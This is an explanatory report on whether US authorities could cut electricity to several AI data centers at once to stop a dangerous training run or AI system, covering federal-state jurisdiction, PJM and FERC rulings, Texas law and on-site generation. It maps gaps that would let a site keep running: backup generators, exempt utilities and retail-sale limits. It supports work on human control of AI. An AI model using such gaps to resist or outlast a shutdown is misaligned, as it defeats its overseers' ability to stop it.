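# Fragmented US utility jurisdiction as an obstacle to a coordinated AI power cut

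## What would a coordinated power cut involve?

A coordinated power cut is a government-ordered loss of electricity at several AI data centers at about the same time, meant to stop the computing there. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers. An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users, and the chips and their cooling equipment need constant power. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a federal estimate that data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity consumption.

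Most of that electricity arrives over the public grid, which looks like a natural place to stop an AI system from outside, but no single organization runs the whole US grid. Federal law divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states, and more than 3,000 companies, cities, cooperatives and agencies sell power to customers.

### The scenario

In a hypothetical coordinated power cut, federal officials conclude that a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) or an AI system already in operation has become too dangerous to leave on and must stop within hours. They decide to cut off its electricity, perhaps because the company refuses to cooperate or because they doubt that its engineers still control the system.

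The order has to reach several sites because the work may be spread across them. Developers can split a single training run across data centers, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in this technique to let many data centers work as one. Copies of a finished model can also run in many places at once. Suppose the officials' list has three sites: one in Virginia that buys from a private utility, one in Texas, and one in a rural county served by a customer-owned cooperative. If two lose power and the third does not, the developer may be able to continue there more slowly.

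Officials would need to disconnect each site from the grid completely. Curtailment, an ordered reduction in the power a customer draws, would probably not be enough, because a company told to use a third less could pause its other work and keep the dangerous run going. Grid operators also practice load shedding, which means cutting customers off on purpose when supply runs short, but they do it to keep the rest of the grid running, regardless of what those customers use the electricity for.

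Even a complete power cut would only interrupt the developer's work, which could resume from a saved copy once power returns. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and nobody yet has a way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett also notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A power cut therefore makes sense while the dangerous system is confined to large sites that the government can find, but it does little after the model's files have leaked.

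### Power as a stop in published proposals

Electricity has a small part in the published plans for halting AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) focus mainly on tracking chips, monitoring their use and limiting the spread of models, and leave emergency shutdown to an appendix. They judge that shutting down an AI system confined to data centers is "relatively technically straightforward". They mention the electrical grid only for the harder case, where a system has spread to personal computers and other scattered machines. For that case they list shutting down parts of the grid, along with electromagnetic-pulse weapons and pervasive cyber weapons, as approaches for further research, and say it is unclear whether stopping such a system is feasible at all. Shutting down parts of the grid would cause a regional blackout, a far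 broader measure than cutting power to a list of known data centers.

Scher and Thiergart come closest to a worked proposal in their catalog of ways for rival countries to prove to each other that they are keeping an AI agreement. One entry, on emergency chip shutdown, is to unplug a data center from both its primary and backup power supplies, since chips without power cannot be training anything. An outside party could check this by monitoring the site's power draw, if it also knew what generators were on site, and perhaps by thermal imaging. The main drawback they see is harm to important non-AI computing in the same building, so they advise against housing the two together. They also describe a narrower option, in which the operator unplugs only certain chips or servers and inspectors or cameras confirm it. Chips stacked on a table are plainly idle, because AI chips need racks, cooling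 and networking to work.

Barnett treats the same step as a fallback for governments that do not trust subtler methods of monitoring. They could power off or physically disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors check, but they would lose the income from their existing models.

These works support the idea that removing power stops the computing. They give much less detail on how a government would cut power to someone unwilling. In both verification schemes, the party that controls the power has agreed to cut it, and the local utility has no role. A utility also couldn't carry out the selective option, because it can disconnect only a whole site or, at best, one of the lines feeding it. All three works come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, so their agreement counts for less than three independent endorsements would.

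### From the power plant to the chips

The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) describes the grid as three linked systems: generation, transmission and distribution. Different parties own, run and regulate each one.

Utilities' power plants generated 52% of US electricity in 2024, and independent producers and combined heat-and-power plants generated the other 48%, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). The owner's staff run each plant, usually on a schedule that a grid operator sets. States have most of the authority over where plants can be built, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate wholesale sales, meaning power sold for resale. Shutting down a plant would be a poor way to stop a data center, because the chips would keep running on electricity from other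 plants. Even when an AI company has a contract with a particular plant, Lawson and colleagues explain, the plant delivers its output to the grid and the data center draws from the grid in a separate transaction.

Transmission lines carry power over long distances at more than 100 kilovolts. Utilities own most of them, but in much of the country a regional grid operator runs the lines of many utilities as one system. The largest operator, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. In the Northwest, Southwest and Southeast, which have no such operator, utilities and federal agencies run their own lines. FERC regulates the rates for interstate transmission, though not on the separate grid that covers most of Texas.

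Distribution is the last stage of delivery, over lower-voltage lines that the local utility owns and operates. State or local authorities regulate it. Some very large customers bypass distribution. Heavy industry, for example, may take power directly from the transmission system, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is likely to do the same. Cutting its power would then mean opening a high-voltage circuit breaker in a substation. The connection agreement determines whether the transmission owner, the local utility or the customer owns that breaker.

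Past that boundary, the equipment belongs to the data center, and neither the utility nor the grid operator runs it. State and local governments issue most of the permits for energy equipment on the site. Many firms rent space or servers in a data center that another company owns and operates, so the company training the model may not control the main switch.

The site may also have its own electricity. Data centers typically keep backup generators, which the utility does not operate, and a few have built power plants as their main supply. These can keep the chips running after the grid supply is cut, for as long as the fuel lasts. Cleanview (2026), a firm that tracks data center projects, counted about 2 gigawatts of main-supply generation on line at four projects in mid-2026, and expected 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Gas turbines at two sites near Memphis owned by the AI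 company xAI made up 1,498 megawatts of the mid-2026 total. Developers had announced far more, about 114 gigawatts of on-site gas power at 115 projects worldwide, almost 90% of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Much of this may never come on line, and Cleanview is skeptical of the schedules for 2027.

### The utilities and their shares

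The local utility is the organization most likely to control the switch, and who regulates it depends largely on who owns it. Investor-owned utilities are private, for-profit companies that accept regulation by a state commission in exchange for a local monopoly. The commission sets their retail rates and allowed profits. Cities own municipal utilities, which the industry groups with public utility districts and other local public bodies as "public power." Electric cooperatives are non-profits owned by their customers, mostly in rural areas. State commissions generally do not regulate public power or cooperatives.

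The figures below are for 2024 and come from APPA's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026). APPA, the trade association for public power, compiles them from data that utilities file with EIA. The sales column shows revenue from retail customers, not the amount of electricity sold.

| Type of provider | Number | Share of customers | Share of retail sales revenue | Usual overseer of retail service |
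|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | 174 | 66.2% | 58.5% | State commission |
| Public power | 1,998 | 15.0% | 14.3% | Local government |
| Cooperatives | 859 | 13.2% | 11.1% | Members or the board they elect |
| Federal agencies | 11 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | Federal government |
| Power marketers | 290 | 4.7% | 13.7% | Varies by state |

Another 39 providers of minor types bring the total to 3,371. The federal row looks negligible because it excludes wholesale sales, and the two big federal suppliers, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration, sell mainly to other utilities.

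The company that sells a data center its electricity may have no equipment to turn off, so ordering that company to cut the power may not work. In states that allow competition, power marketers sell electricity that reaches the customer over a utility's wires. Companies that sold only the energy and left delivery to others accounted for 15% of US retail sales by volume in 2024, according to EIA. EIA's *Power marketers are increasing their share of U.S. retail electricity sales* (2018) reports that the broader class of competitive power marketers supplied about 21% in 2016, up from 11% in 2005, while the investor-owned utilities' share fell from 62% to 52%.

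The total number of providers overstates the problem, because a coordinated power cut would involve only the suppliers of the sites on the list, which might be five or ten of the 3,371. About half of the public power utilities serve 2,000 customers or fewer, and only 30 serve more than 100,000. Lawson and colleagues report that 15 states accounted for 80% of the electricity used by data centers in 2024. Barnett adds that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. None of these national shares shows how AI data centers are divided among the types of utility, though, and even three sites can have a private company, a city and a cooperative as their suppliers.

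### Authority, control and duty

When people ask who could turn off a data center, they may be asking about legal authority, operational control or a duty to obey. Legal authority is the right to order the cut, and it must come from a law that covers the order's purpose. Operational control is the ability to open the breaker, either remotely or by sending a crew. A duty to obey falls on whoever receives the order, who may otherwise treat it as a request.

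The three often belong to different people. FERC can set rules for the companies under its jurisdiction and penalize those that break them, but it has no control room from which to disconnect a customer. A utility's dispatcher may be able to drop a large customer within minutes, but the utility's service terms and emergency procedures limit the reasons for doing so. Reliability coordinators give real-time instructions to grid companies across a wide area, but their powers exist to keep the grid stable. The data center's own staff can always shut down their servers and generators, so an order to the AI company is the obvious alternative to an order to its utility.

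Texas grid operators can already cut data center demand by gigawatts to prevent a grid emergency. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, forecast that peak demand on the main Texas grid in summer 2026 would be 3.7 gigawatts, or 4.6%, below the previous summer's. According to Lawson and colleagues, it expected the drop because operators could now curtail more data centers. But this doesn't settle whether anyone could lawfully use the same controls to stop a dangerous training run when the grid has power to spare.

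In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators, encouraging them to direct data centers and similar customers onto backup power "as a last resort" in grid emergencies. This encouragement alone created no duty to comply, and a data center that did switch would keep its chips running on backup generators.

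## Where does federal power over electricity stop?

FERC's ordinary authority does not cover the sale of electricity to a data center. FERC regulates the interstate lines that carry the power and the wholesale deals that supply the local utility, but the utility's sale to the data center is a retail sale, which Congress left to the states. FERC therefore has no general power to tell a utility to stop serving a particular customer. Federal officials, states and grid operators have argued since 2025 over how data centers fit this division. In the case closest to a power cut, FERC in October 2026 rejected most of a plan by the regional grid operator PJM to interrupt power to some new data centers before other customers.

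### The line in the Federal Power Act

Congress set this limit in 1935 with the Federal Power Act. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price at which a local utility sold power to the Attleboro Steam and Electric Company, across the border in Massachusetts. No federal agency regulated such sales either, so the Act gave the job to the Federal Power Commission, which FERC replaced in 1977.

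Section 201(b) of the Act applies federal regulation to "the transmission of electric energy in interstate commerce" and to wholesale sales in interstate commerce, but not to "any other sale of electric energy." A sale is wholesale under the Act only if the buyer resells the power, so a data center that draws 1,000 megawatts and uses all of it is a retail customer, just as a household is. With specific exceptions, the subsection also bars FERC from regulating power plants, local distribution lines and lines that carry power only within one state.

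A large AI campus may connect directly to a transmission line that FERC regulates but buy its electricity in a sale that FERC does not regulate. The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in *New York v. FERC* (2002). Some states had made utilities split retail service into separate charges for energy and delivery, and the Court agreed that FERC could regulate the transmission part of that service. It also allowed FERC not to regulate transmission where a utility still sold energy and delivery together.

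PJM's tariff (its FERC-approved rates and rules) makes the same distinction. Its definition of an eligible transmission customer, reproduced in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), covers utilities, power marketers, federal power agencies and companies that generate power for resale. A retail customer qualifies only if it takes transmission as a separate service that the state requires the utility to offer or that the transmission owner offers voluntarily. In many cases, then, a data center is the customer of a utility that is itself PJM's customer.

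The Act limits FERC's purposes as well as the transactions it can regulate. FERC's main tools are section 205, which requires utilities to file their rates and terms for approval, and section 206, which lets FERC replace terms it finds unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted the commission to prohibit employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the "public interest" in the Act means plentiful electricity at reasonable rates, and doesn't give the commission a general mandate to promote the public welfare. If preventing racial discrimination was outside that purpose, preventing a dangerous AI training run probably is too, unless the AI system threatened the electricity supply itself.

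### The utilities that the Act exempts

Many utilities are outside FERC's ordinary jurisdiction even when they own interstate transmission lines or sell wholesale power. Section 201(f) exempts the federal government, the states, their political subdivisions and anything they wholly own. The exemption covers city utilities, public utility districts, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration.

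The same subsection exempts an electric cooperative if it has financing under the Rural Electrification Act, a New Deal lending law, or if it sells less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. A data center that draws a constant 500 megawatts uses about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year, so one such customer could push a small cooperative over the limit. The cooperative would still be exempt as long as it had financing under the Act.

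FERC's June 2026 order to PJM and its transmission owners shows how unevenly federal jurisdiction applies within one region. FERC required Old Dominion Electric Cooperative and Allegheny Electric Cooperative to respond. It did not require responses from East Kentucky Power Cooperative, Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative or the city utilities of Cleveland and Hamilton, Ohio, because section 201(f) exempts them. FERC can still review the exempt owners' transmission rates because they are part of PJM's tariff, for which PJM is accountable to FERC. That gives FERC some indirect influence over what a city utility charges for the use of its lines, but no authority to order the city to disconnect a customer.

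Congress listed several provisions that bind these utilities despite the exemption. The most important day to day is section 215, which covers mandatory reliability standards. A cooperative or city utility that helps run the high-voltage grid has to follow those standards, which exist to prevent blackouts and equipment damage.

### How close a wholesale rule can come to a retail customer

Wholesale rules can affect retail customers, and the Supreme Court considered how far they may go in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016). The case was about demand response, in which a customer accepts payment for using less electricity than usual at a busy time. Grid operators match supply and demand through auctions. When demand is high they have to call on expensive plants, which raise the price for every buyer. A factory that agrees to draw 20 megawatts less can take the place of a 20-megawatt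 plant. FERC's Order No. 745, from 2011, told grid operators to pay the factory the same price as the plant, provided that the reduction saved wholesale buyers more than it cost them. (In practice a specialist company usually bundles many customers' offers and bids for them.)

The Electric Power Supply Association, a trade group for power generators, objected that FERC was regulating retail sales by paying retail customers not to buy electricity. A federal appeals court agreed in 2014, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to two. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on FERC's authority over practices "affecting" wholesale rates. She limited that authority to practices that affect those rates directly, since almost anything, from steel prices to wages, affects them somehow. Payments inside a wholesale auction easily met that test. In her view, they also did not amount to retail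 regulation, because FERC was setting terms for the wholesale market, even if retail bills changed as a result.

An ordered power cut would lack the features that made this program acceptable: customers chose whether to offer a reduction, they were paid for it, and state regulators could forbid customers in their state to take part. In an example she called far-fetched, Kagan wrote that FERC could not compel every consumer to buy a certain amount of electricity at retail, however much that changed wholesale prices, because it would be setting the terms of a retail sale. An order that a data center buy no electricity at all looks like the same kind of rule. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, would have blocked even this voluntary program, and neither opinion supports compulsion.

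### The dispute over connecting data centers

The recent proceedings deal with how data centers connect, who pays for the equipment and what happens in a shortage. Nobody in them has asked FERC to cut off a customer's power because of what its computers were doing. They are relevant because FERC had to decide, several times in a year, how far it could go toward controlling a data center's supply.

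Energy Secretary Chris Wright started the dispute on October 23, 2025, when he asked FERC to take charge of how large loads connect to the interstate transmission system. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Secretary propose a rule and set a deadline but leaves the decision to FERC, an independent commission. Wright proposed standard procedures and agreements for new loads above 20 megawatts, including those that share a connection with a power plant. The department asserted that FERC already has jurisdiction over such connections, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC has set the terms for connecting power plants to transmission lines since 2003, and the department considered large loads on the same lines a similar case. It said states would keep their authority over retail electricity sales.

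State regulators did not accept that connecting a customer can be separated so easily from selling it electricity. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents the state commissions, urged FERC to leave the connection of retail customers to the states. A utility can't serve a customer it hasn't connected, so whoever controls the connection also has a strong influence over the service.

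FERC's next major decision, *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (December 18, 2025), was narrower. It covered co-location, in which a data center connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the PJM grid. FERC found PJM's tariff unreasonable because its terms for these sites were unclear and inconsistent, and because it offered no service for customers that can limit what they take from the grid. FERC required PJM to write new terms. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* lists four transmission services that PJM must offer. Under some of them, a site with its own plant can reserve less grid power than the total power it uses. For example, a data center that uses 500 megawatts might reserve only 100 from the grid and could not count on getting more.

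FERC affirmed that the states have "exclusive authority" over the specific terms of retail sales, retail rate design and where power plants go, according to Foley & Lardner. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) adds that FERC can assign the cost of transmission to the utility that takes the service for a data center, but the state alone decides how the utility passes that cost on to individual customers.

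In March 2026 FERC denied a complaint that sought to establish that PJM could refuse large loads such as new data centers, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for abuse of the region's power markets, had filed the complaint. FERC pointed to other open cases that dealt with the same issues. Its denial left the legal question undecided and did not give PJM the power to refuse those loads.

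FERC gave its broader answer to Wright's request on June 18, 2026, in six orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. It told each operator to justify its existing tariff or explain what changes would fix it. In the PJM order, FERC wanted terms for applications, studies and daily operations, a clearer account of the costs of grid upgrades, and services for "flexible" large loads, which it defined as loads willing and able to limit their use of the grid under certain conditions.

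FERC worded the PJM order to try to stay within its jurisdiction. The order repeatedly refers to eligible customers taking transmission service "on behalf of" large loads. FERC was regulating the utility's use of the transmission system, and the data center appears mainly as the reason the utility needs it. The order also defines a large load narrowly, as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts, and not co-located with a power plant. FERC added that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. The reforms therefore mostly exclude AI data centers already in operation, which a halt would have to reach first.

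According to White & Case, FERC directed its June orders only at regional grid operators and left the rulemaking open for possible action elsewhere. The orders did not cover regions without such an operator or the separate Texas grid.

Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC's June orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash." Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to produce them, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*. Advocates for electricity customers in five states argued that the PJM order failed to settle who pays for new grid equipment, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

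### PJM's plan to interrupt new data centers first

Demand in PJM is growing much faster than supply. PJM expects its peak demand to rise by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30. It secures future supply through capacity auctions, in which power plant owners accept payment for promising to be available in a later year. The July 2026 auction, for 2028–29, fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to an article for investors, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

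On August 13, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The plan applied to new loads of 50 megawatts or more that had not secured enough generation of their own by June 1, 2027. In extreme conditions these customers would have to cut their use before anyone else, including customers in programs that pay them to reduce demand, as Tom's Hardware explains in *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. The new customers would receive some compensation, and data centers already on the grid were exempt.

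Two other rules went with it. Under "Bring Your Own New Capacity," a data center could avoid being first in line for power cuts by contracting for new supply. From the 2029–30 auction, PJM would stop buying capacity for customers that remained in the interruptible group. Gayed considers that last change the most important of the three, since it would have removed those customers from the calculation of how much supply the region has to buy.

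Even if FERC had approved all of this, the plan would not have stopped much computing, because PJM expected data centers to switch to their backup generators.

PJM also could not carry out the plan alone. Its board intended to make local electric distributors implement the service, according to the National Law Review. When PJM announced the proposal, Reuters reported that the company acknowledged it had no authority to single out data centers for a cut, even in a shortage, and would need the cooperation of individual state governments. The Reuters text is quoted in a post on the technology site Slashdot, *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*.

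FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, in docket ER26-3515. It objected that several provisions appeared to "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads," most of which are retail customers. Gayed also quotes FERC's complaint that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." The Hill's report, excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists as *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), quotes the commissioners as saying that the Act "leaves to the states alone" any sale that is not wholesale, "most notably any retail sale." This wording is close to Kagan's in 2016.

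FERC also thought PJM's plan might be discriminatory, Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM would have treated new data centers worse than existing ones that put the same strain on the grid, and federal law requires a good reason for treating similar customers differently. A plan that covered old and new sites alike might avoid this objection, but it would still face the one about state jurisdiction over retail customers.

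FERC accepted only two modest measures, the 50-megawatt definition of a large load and a Large Load Registry, effective October 12. PJM proposed that the registry track the location and power draw of every site of that size in its territory, and whether the site brings its own supply. This could be the most useful part of the plan for a government that wanted to halt AI development, because it would help officials find the sites and estimate which ones could run without the grid. The registry wouldn't show which company was training a model at a site, and it covers only PJM's region.

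The ruling does not settle the matter. FERC wrote only that provisions "appear" to intrude and found that they may be discriminatory. PJM can file a new version. Under the Act, parties have 30 days to ask FERC for a rehearing, and they must ask before they can appeal to a court. No court has yet reviewed the October reasoning.

This reasoning still allows ordinary load shedding. When supply runs out, PJM tells each transmission owner how many megawatts to drop, and the local companies choose which circuits to open. Retail customers lose power, sometimes within minutes, on an instruction from a grid operator that FERC regulates. But a coordinated power cut has to target specific customers, and the number of megawatts hardly matters. If PJM told a utility to drop 300 megawatts in northern Virginia, the utility could comply by blacking out suburbs and leave the AI data center running.

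FERC had been more welcoming to a PJM proposal that dealt only with the wholesale market. On September 29 it accepted a special purchase of new generating capacity, though it suspended the start until February 28, 2027, and ordered a hearing on who should pay. Buying more supply is clearly wholesale business, but it is much harder to classify a decision about who goes without power that way.

Grid operators filed their next round of reforms in November 2026. PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and making costs easier to see. These proposals are mostly about connecting data centers to the grid.

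### What each side wants

The Energy Department wants data centers to connect quickly and pay their own costs, and its 2025 request to FERC would have expanded federal authority for that purpose. In October 2026 it made another filing with FERC, which Howland described as rare in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). The department wanted PJM to be able to track whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it. It has not asked FERC for a way to turn data centers off for reasons unrelated to the grid.

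State regulators have defended their authority over retail service, and the October order largely upheld their position. They don't necessarily oppose interrupting data centers, though. If a grid operator can't choose which retail customers to interrupt, a state commission may be able to do so through the terms it approves for the utilities it regulates.

Data center companies favor faster and more uniform connections, which a stronger federal role might bring, but they oppose compulsory interruption. In the summer of 2025, PJM proposed an earlier version of its plan that included a mandatory class of new load with no guaranteed supply. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, and several large technology companies opposed it. PJM dropped the mandatory element that autumn but returned to the idea in 2026. Some companies are avoiding the shortage by contracting for their own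 supply. Three days before the October order, Google signed a 20-year contract for 890 megawatts of new nuclear output from the power company Constellation, Gayed reports.

These alignments could change in a real halt. A developer that had welcomed federal authority over connections might argue that its electricity supply was purely a state matter, and it could quote FERC's October order in court.

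### Could FERC act through the transmission line?

If an AI campus connects directly to an interstate transmission line, FERC has jurisdiction over that line and could try to order its owner to stop delivering power to the campus. Such an order would leave the campus's retail contract formally unchanged.

This argument has some force because it resembles the Energy Department's own case for regulating connections, but it would face legal obstacles. Where the utility is the transmission customer, an order to stop deliveries to one site would single out a retail customer for disconnection, which FERC said PJM could not do. Transmission owners must also serve similar customers on similar terms, so FERC would need a reason to treat this one differently, and under the *NAACP* decision that reason would have to concern electricity. Grid owners exempt under section 201(f) would have a further defense.

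Section 206 is also slow. FERC has to give notice, hold a hearing (often on paper) and find the existing terms unlawful before it can impose new ones. The Secretary made his request in October 2025, and more than a year later the grid operators were still filing proposals. Officials could not use such a proceeding to stop a training run within hours.

The method could help only if FERC approved the terms in advance. If FERC eventually accepts the department's view, it could require standard agreements for large loads that connect to transmission, specifying when the breaker's owner may open it. A data center that signed one would have consented to being disconnected under those conditions, which would avoid much of the difficulty of compelling it. So far, though, the conditions under discussion are shortages and strain on the grid. A clause about dangerous AI would need a justification that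 the Federal Power Act does not obviously supply, and terms written only for new connections would not cover any data center already running.

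## Why is Texas governed separately?

FERC has even less control over the electricity supply of a data center in Dallas than of one in Virginia. Most of Texas has its own grid, and because the power on it stays inside the state, the Federal Power Act leaves transmission and wholesale sales there to Texas, as well as retail sales. Texas used this authority in 2025 to pass Senate Bill 6, which lets the grid operator have utilities interrupt new data centers, but only during grid emergencies. FERC stopped PJM from doing something similar in October 2026.

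The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates this grid. According to FERC's *ERCOT Website*, ERCOT manages power for 24 million customers over more than 46,000 miles of transmission lines and accounts for about 90% of the electricity load in Texas.

### How the grid stays inside one state

FERC's ordinary authority requires that power move in interstate commerce, which is easy to show on most of the US grid. Generators in many states run in sync, and their power spreads over all the connected lines, regardless of who sold it to whom. A utility that joins such a grid therefore can't keep its electricity within its own state.

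ERCOT's lines do not join the neighboring grids in this way. Nearly all the power they carry is generated and used in Texas, so FERC treats ERCOT's transmission as intrastate. FERC accepts that sections 203, 205 and 206 of the Act do not apply to transmission wholly within ERCOT. Section 203 covers mergers, and FERC used sections 205 and 206 in its disputes with PJM. FERC's *Investigation of Bulk Power Markets* (2000) traces the system to the Second World War, when Texas utilities coordinated to send spare power to the Gulf Coast. The utilities found that staying connected made their service more reliable, and they formed ERCOT in 1970.

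ERCOT has a few links to other grids. The North and East ties connect it to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) grid. Equipment at each tie converts alternating current to direct current and back, so operators can send a chosen amount of power across without synchronizing the two grids.

Power on these ties crosses a state line, but Congress wrote an exception that covers it. Sections 210 and 211 of the Act let FERC order a company to connect its lines or carry someone else's power. A company that complies with such an order does not become subject to FERC's jurisdiction for any other purpose (FERC, 2007). FERC ordered the North and East ties under those sections, so the Texas companies could carry the power without becoming "public utilities" under full federal regulation.

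Texas's grid also has ties to Mexico, which caused a subtler problem. Developers had proposed a line between Mexico's national grid and Nogales, Arizona, and the Mexican government wanted to connect that grid to the separate one in Baja California. Power from another US state might then have reached Texas through Mexico. FERC ruled in 2018 that its jurisdiction over service on the Mexican ties would not make any ERCOT utility a public utility, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2018), a law firm's publication.

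Texas officials have guarded this status closely. E&E News' *In Texas, specter of FERC jurisdiction stirs concern* describes a memo in which DeAnn Walker, then chair of the state's utility commission, warned that a "commingling of power" between ERCOT and the rest of the country could establish federal jurisdiction. She noted that a company planning a new link could first ask FERC to declare that the link would not change ERCOT's status.

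### Where federal rules still apply

The most important federal rules inside ERCOT are the mandatory reliability standards under section 215. The Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future* explains that FERC regulates the reliability of the whole US high-voltage system, including every part of it in Texas. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards and monitors compliance. They apply to the equipment and power plants that keep the transmission network running, but Congress excluded local distribution lines. A Texas grid company therefore has to prepare for emergencies much like one in Ohio, but the standards don't let federal officials single out a site that is operating normally and have its power cut.

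FERC can also open the grid to more users by ordering utilities in ERCOT to carry power for other companies or to connect cogeneration plants, which produce both electricity and useful heat. A separate section of the Act lets the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders that apply in ERCOT.

Some of Texas is outside ERCOT, including El Paso, most of the Panhandle and parts of East Texas. FERC regulates the wholesale rates of utilities there and oversees the markets they take part in. The Texas commission still regulates the retail service of private utilities in these areas, but ERCOT's control room has no authority over their grids. If the officials' list had one site near Dallas and another in El Paso, the officials would need to work with two grid operators.

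### Who gives orders inside ERCOT

The Public Utility Commission of Texas combines roles that other states share with FERC. It regulates the companies that own transmission and local distribution lines, and it oversees ERCOT. State law requires the commission to certify an independent organization to keep the regional network reliable and run the accounts between buyers and sellers, and it has certified ERCOT.

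ERCOT gives the real-time instructions. In 2000, nine control areas still ran separate parts of the system, but the commission had decided to merge them under ERCOT. ERCOT can now issue an emergency instruction for the whole grid from one control room, which removes one of the divisions that would slow a coordinated power cut elsewhere.

A 1999 Texas law made private utilities split generation, delivery and retail sales into separate businesses. In much of the state, a wires company such as Oncor, which serves the Dallas area, now delivers electricity but does not sell it. A data center in these areas buys its power from one of the competing retail providers, which cannot physically disconnect it, so officials who wanted to cut the power would have to deal with the wires company.

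Cities and cooperatives did not have to adopt this system. Austin and San Antonio, for example, kept their own utilities, which both deliver and sell power. The commission has much less authority over retail service from city and cooperative utilities, but they must take part when ERCOT orders load shedding. Public.Law's *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076*, an online copy of the statute, divides that duty among cooperatives, city utilities and wires companies according to each territory's past seasonal peak demand. Texas therefore has a chain of command that covers different types of utility, but the statute provides for it only during an energy emergency.

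### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. At the time, ERCOT expected 130 to 150 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The system's peak demand in 2024 was 86 gigawatts. Legislators wanted to attract data centers without causing shortages for other customers.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) has four provisions for reducing a large customer's demand, and they differ in whom they cover and when they apply.

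| Provision | Sites covered | What triggers it | Who gives the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-shedding rule | High-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | "Firm load shed" on the ERCOT grid | ERCOT orders the load shedding and the local utility curtails the site |
| Backup-power rule | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts that can supply at least half their own demand | ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | ERCOT directs the utility, which directs the customer |
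| Voluntary program | Customers of at least 75 megawatts that sell ERCOT a promise to cut demand | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | ERCOT |
| Co-location conditions | New large loads that share a site with an existing power plant | Events that the commission specifies | Depends on the commission's order |

Firm load shed cuts power to customers who never agreed to an interruption, as happened across Texas in February 2021. The load-shedding rule comes closest to a compulsory power cut. It applies to customers that take power at transmission voltage, as a large AI campus probably would, and has no minimum size in megawatts. Each cooperative, city utility and wires company must work out a protocol for curtailing such a customer and install "any necessary equipment or technology" before connecting it.

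The Act does not specify what that equipment is. It might be a breaker the utility can open remotely or a control system on the customer's side that responds to a signal. The difference hardly matters in an ordinary shortage, when the data center has good reasons to cooperate. But if the developer opposed a halt, only a switch the utility controls would be dependable.

The backup-power rule lets the customer either reduce its demand or run its own generators to keep its chips working. Legislators defined "backup" by whether the plant can export electricity to the grid, so a large private gas plant could count if it can't. Sites must still comply with air pollution limits, so a data center whose permit restricts its diesel generators might have to reduce its computing.

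This rule also requires a new site to tell its utility about its backup generation, and the utility must pass this information to ERCOT. Officials planning a halt could use the information in the same way as PJM's new registry of large loads. Other details that ERCOT collects under the Act are confidential if they are customer-specific or commercially sensitive.

The Act largely does not apply to existing data centers. The load-shedding rule does not cover a campus that connected in 2025, although it would probably cover a new high-voltage connection there. One campus could therefore have some buildings with the required equipment and others without it. In a severe shortage, a utility might still disconnect the older buildings in the ordinary way, without the special arrangements the Act requires for the new ones.

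### The commission's rules so far

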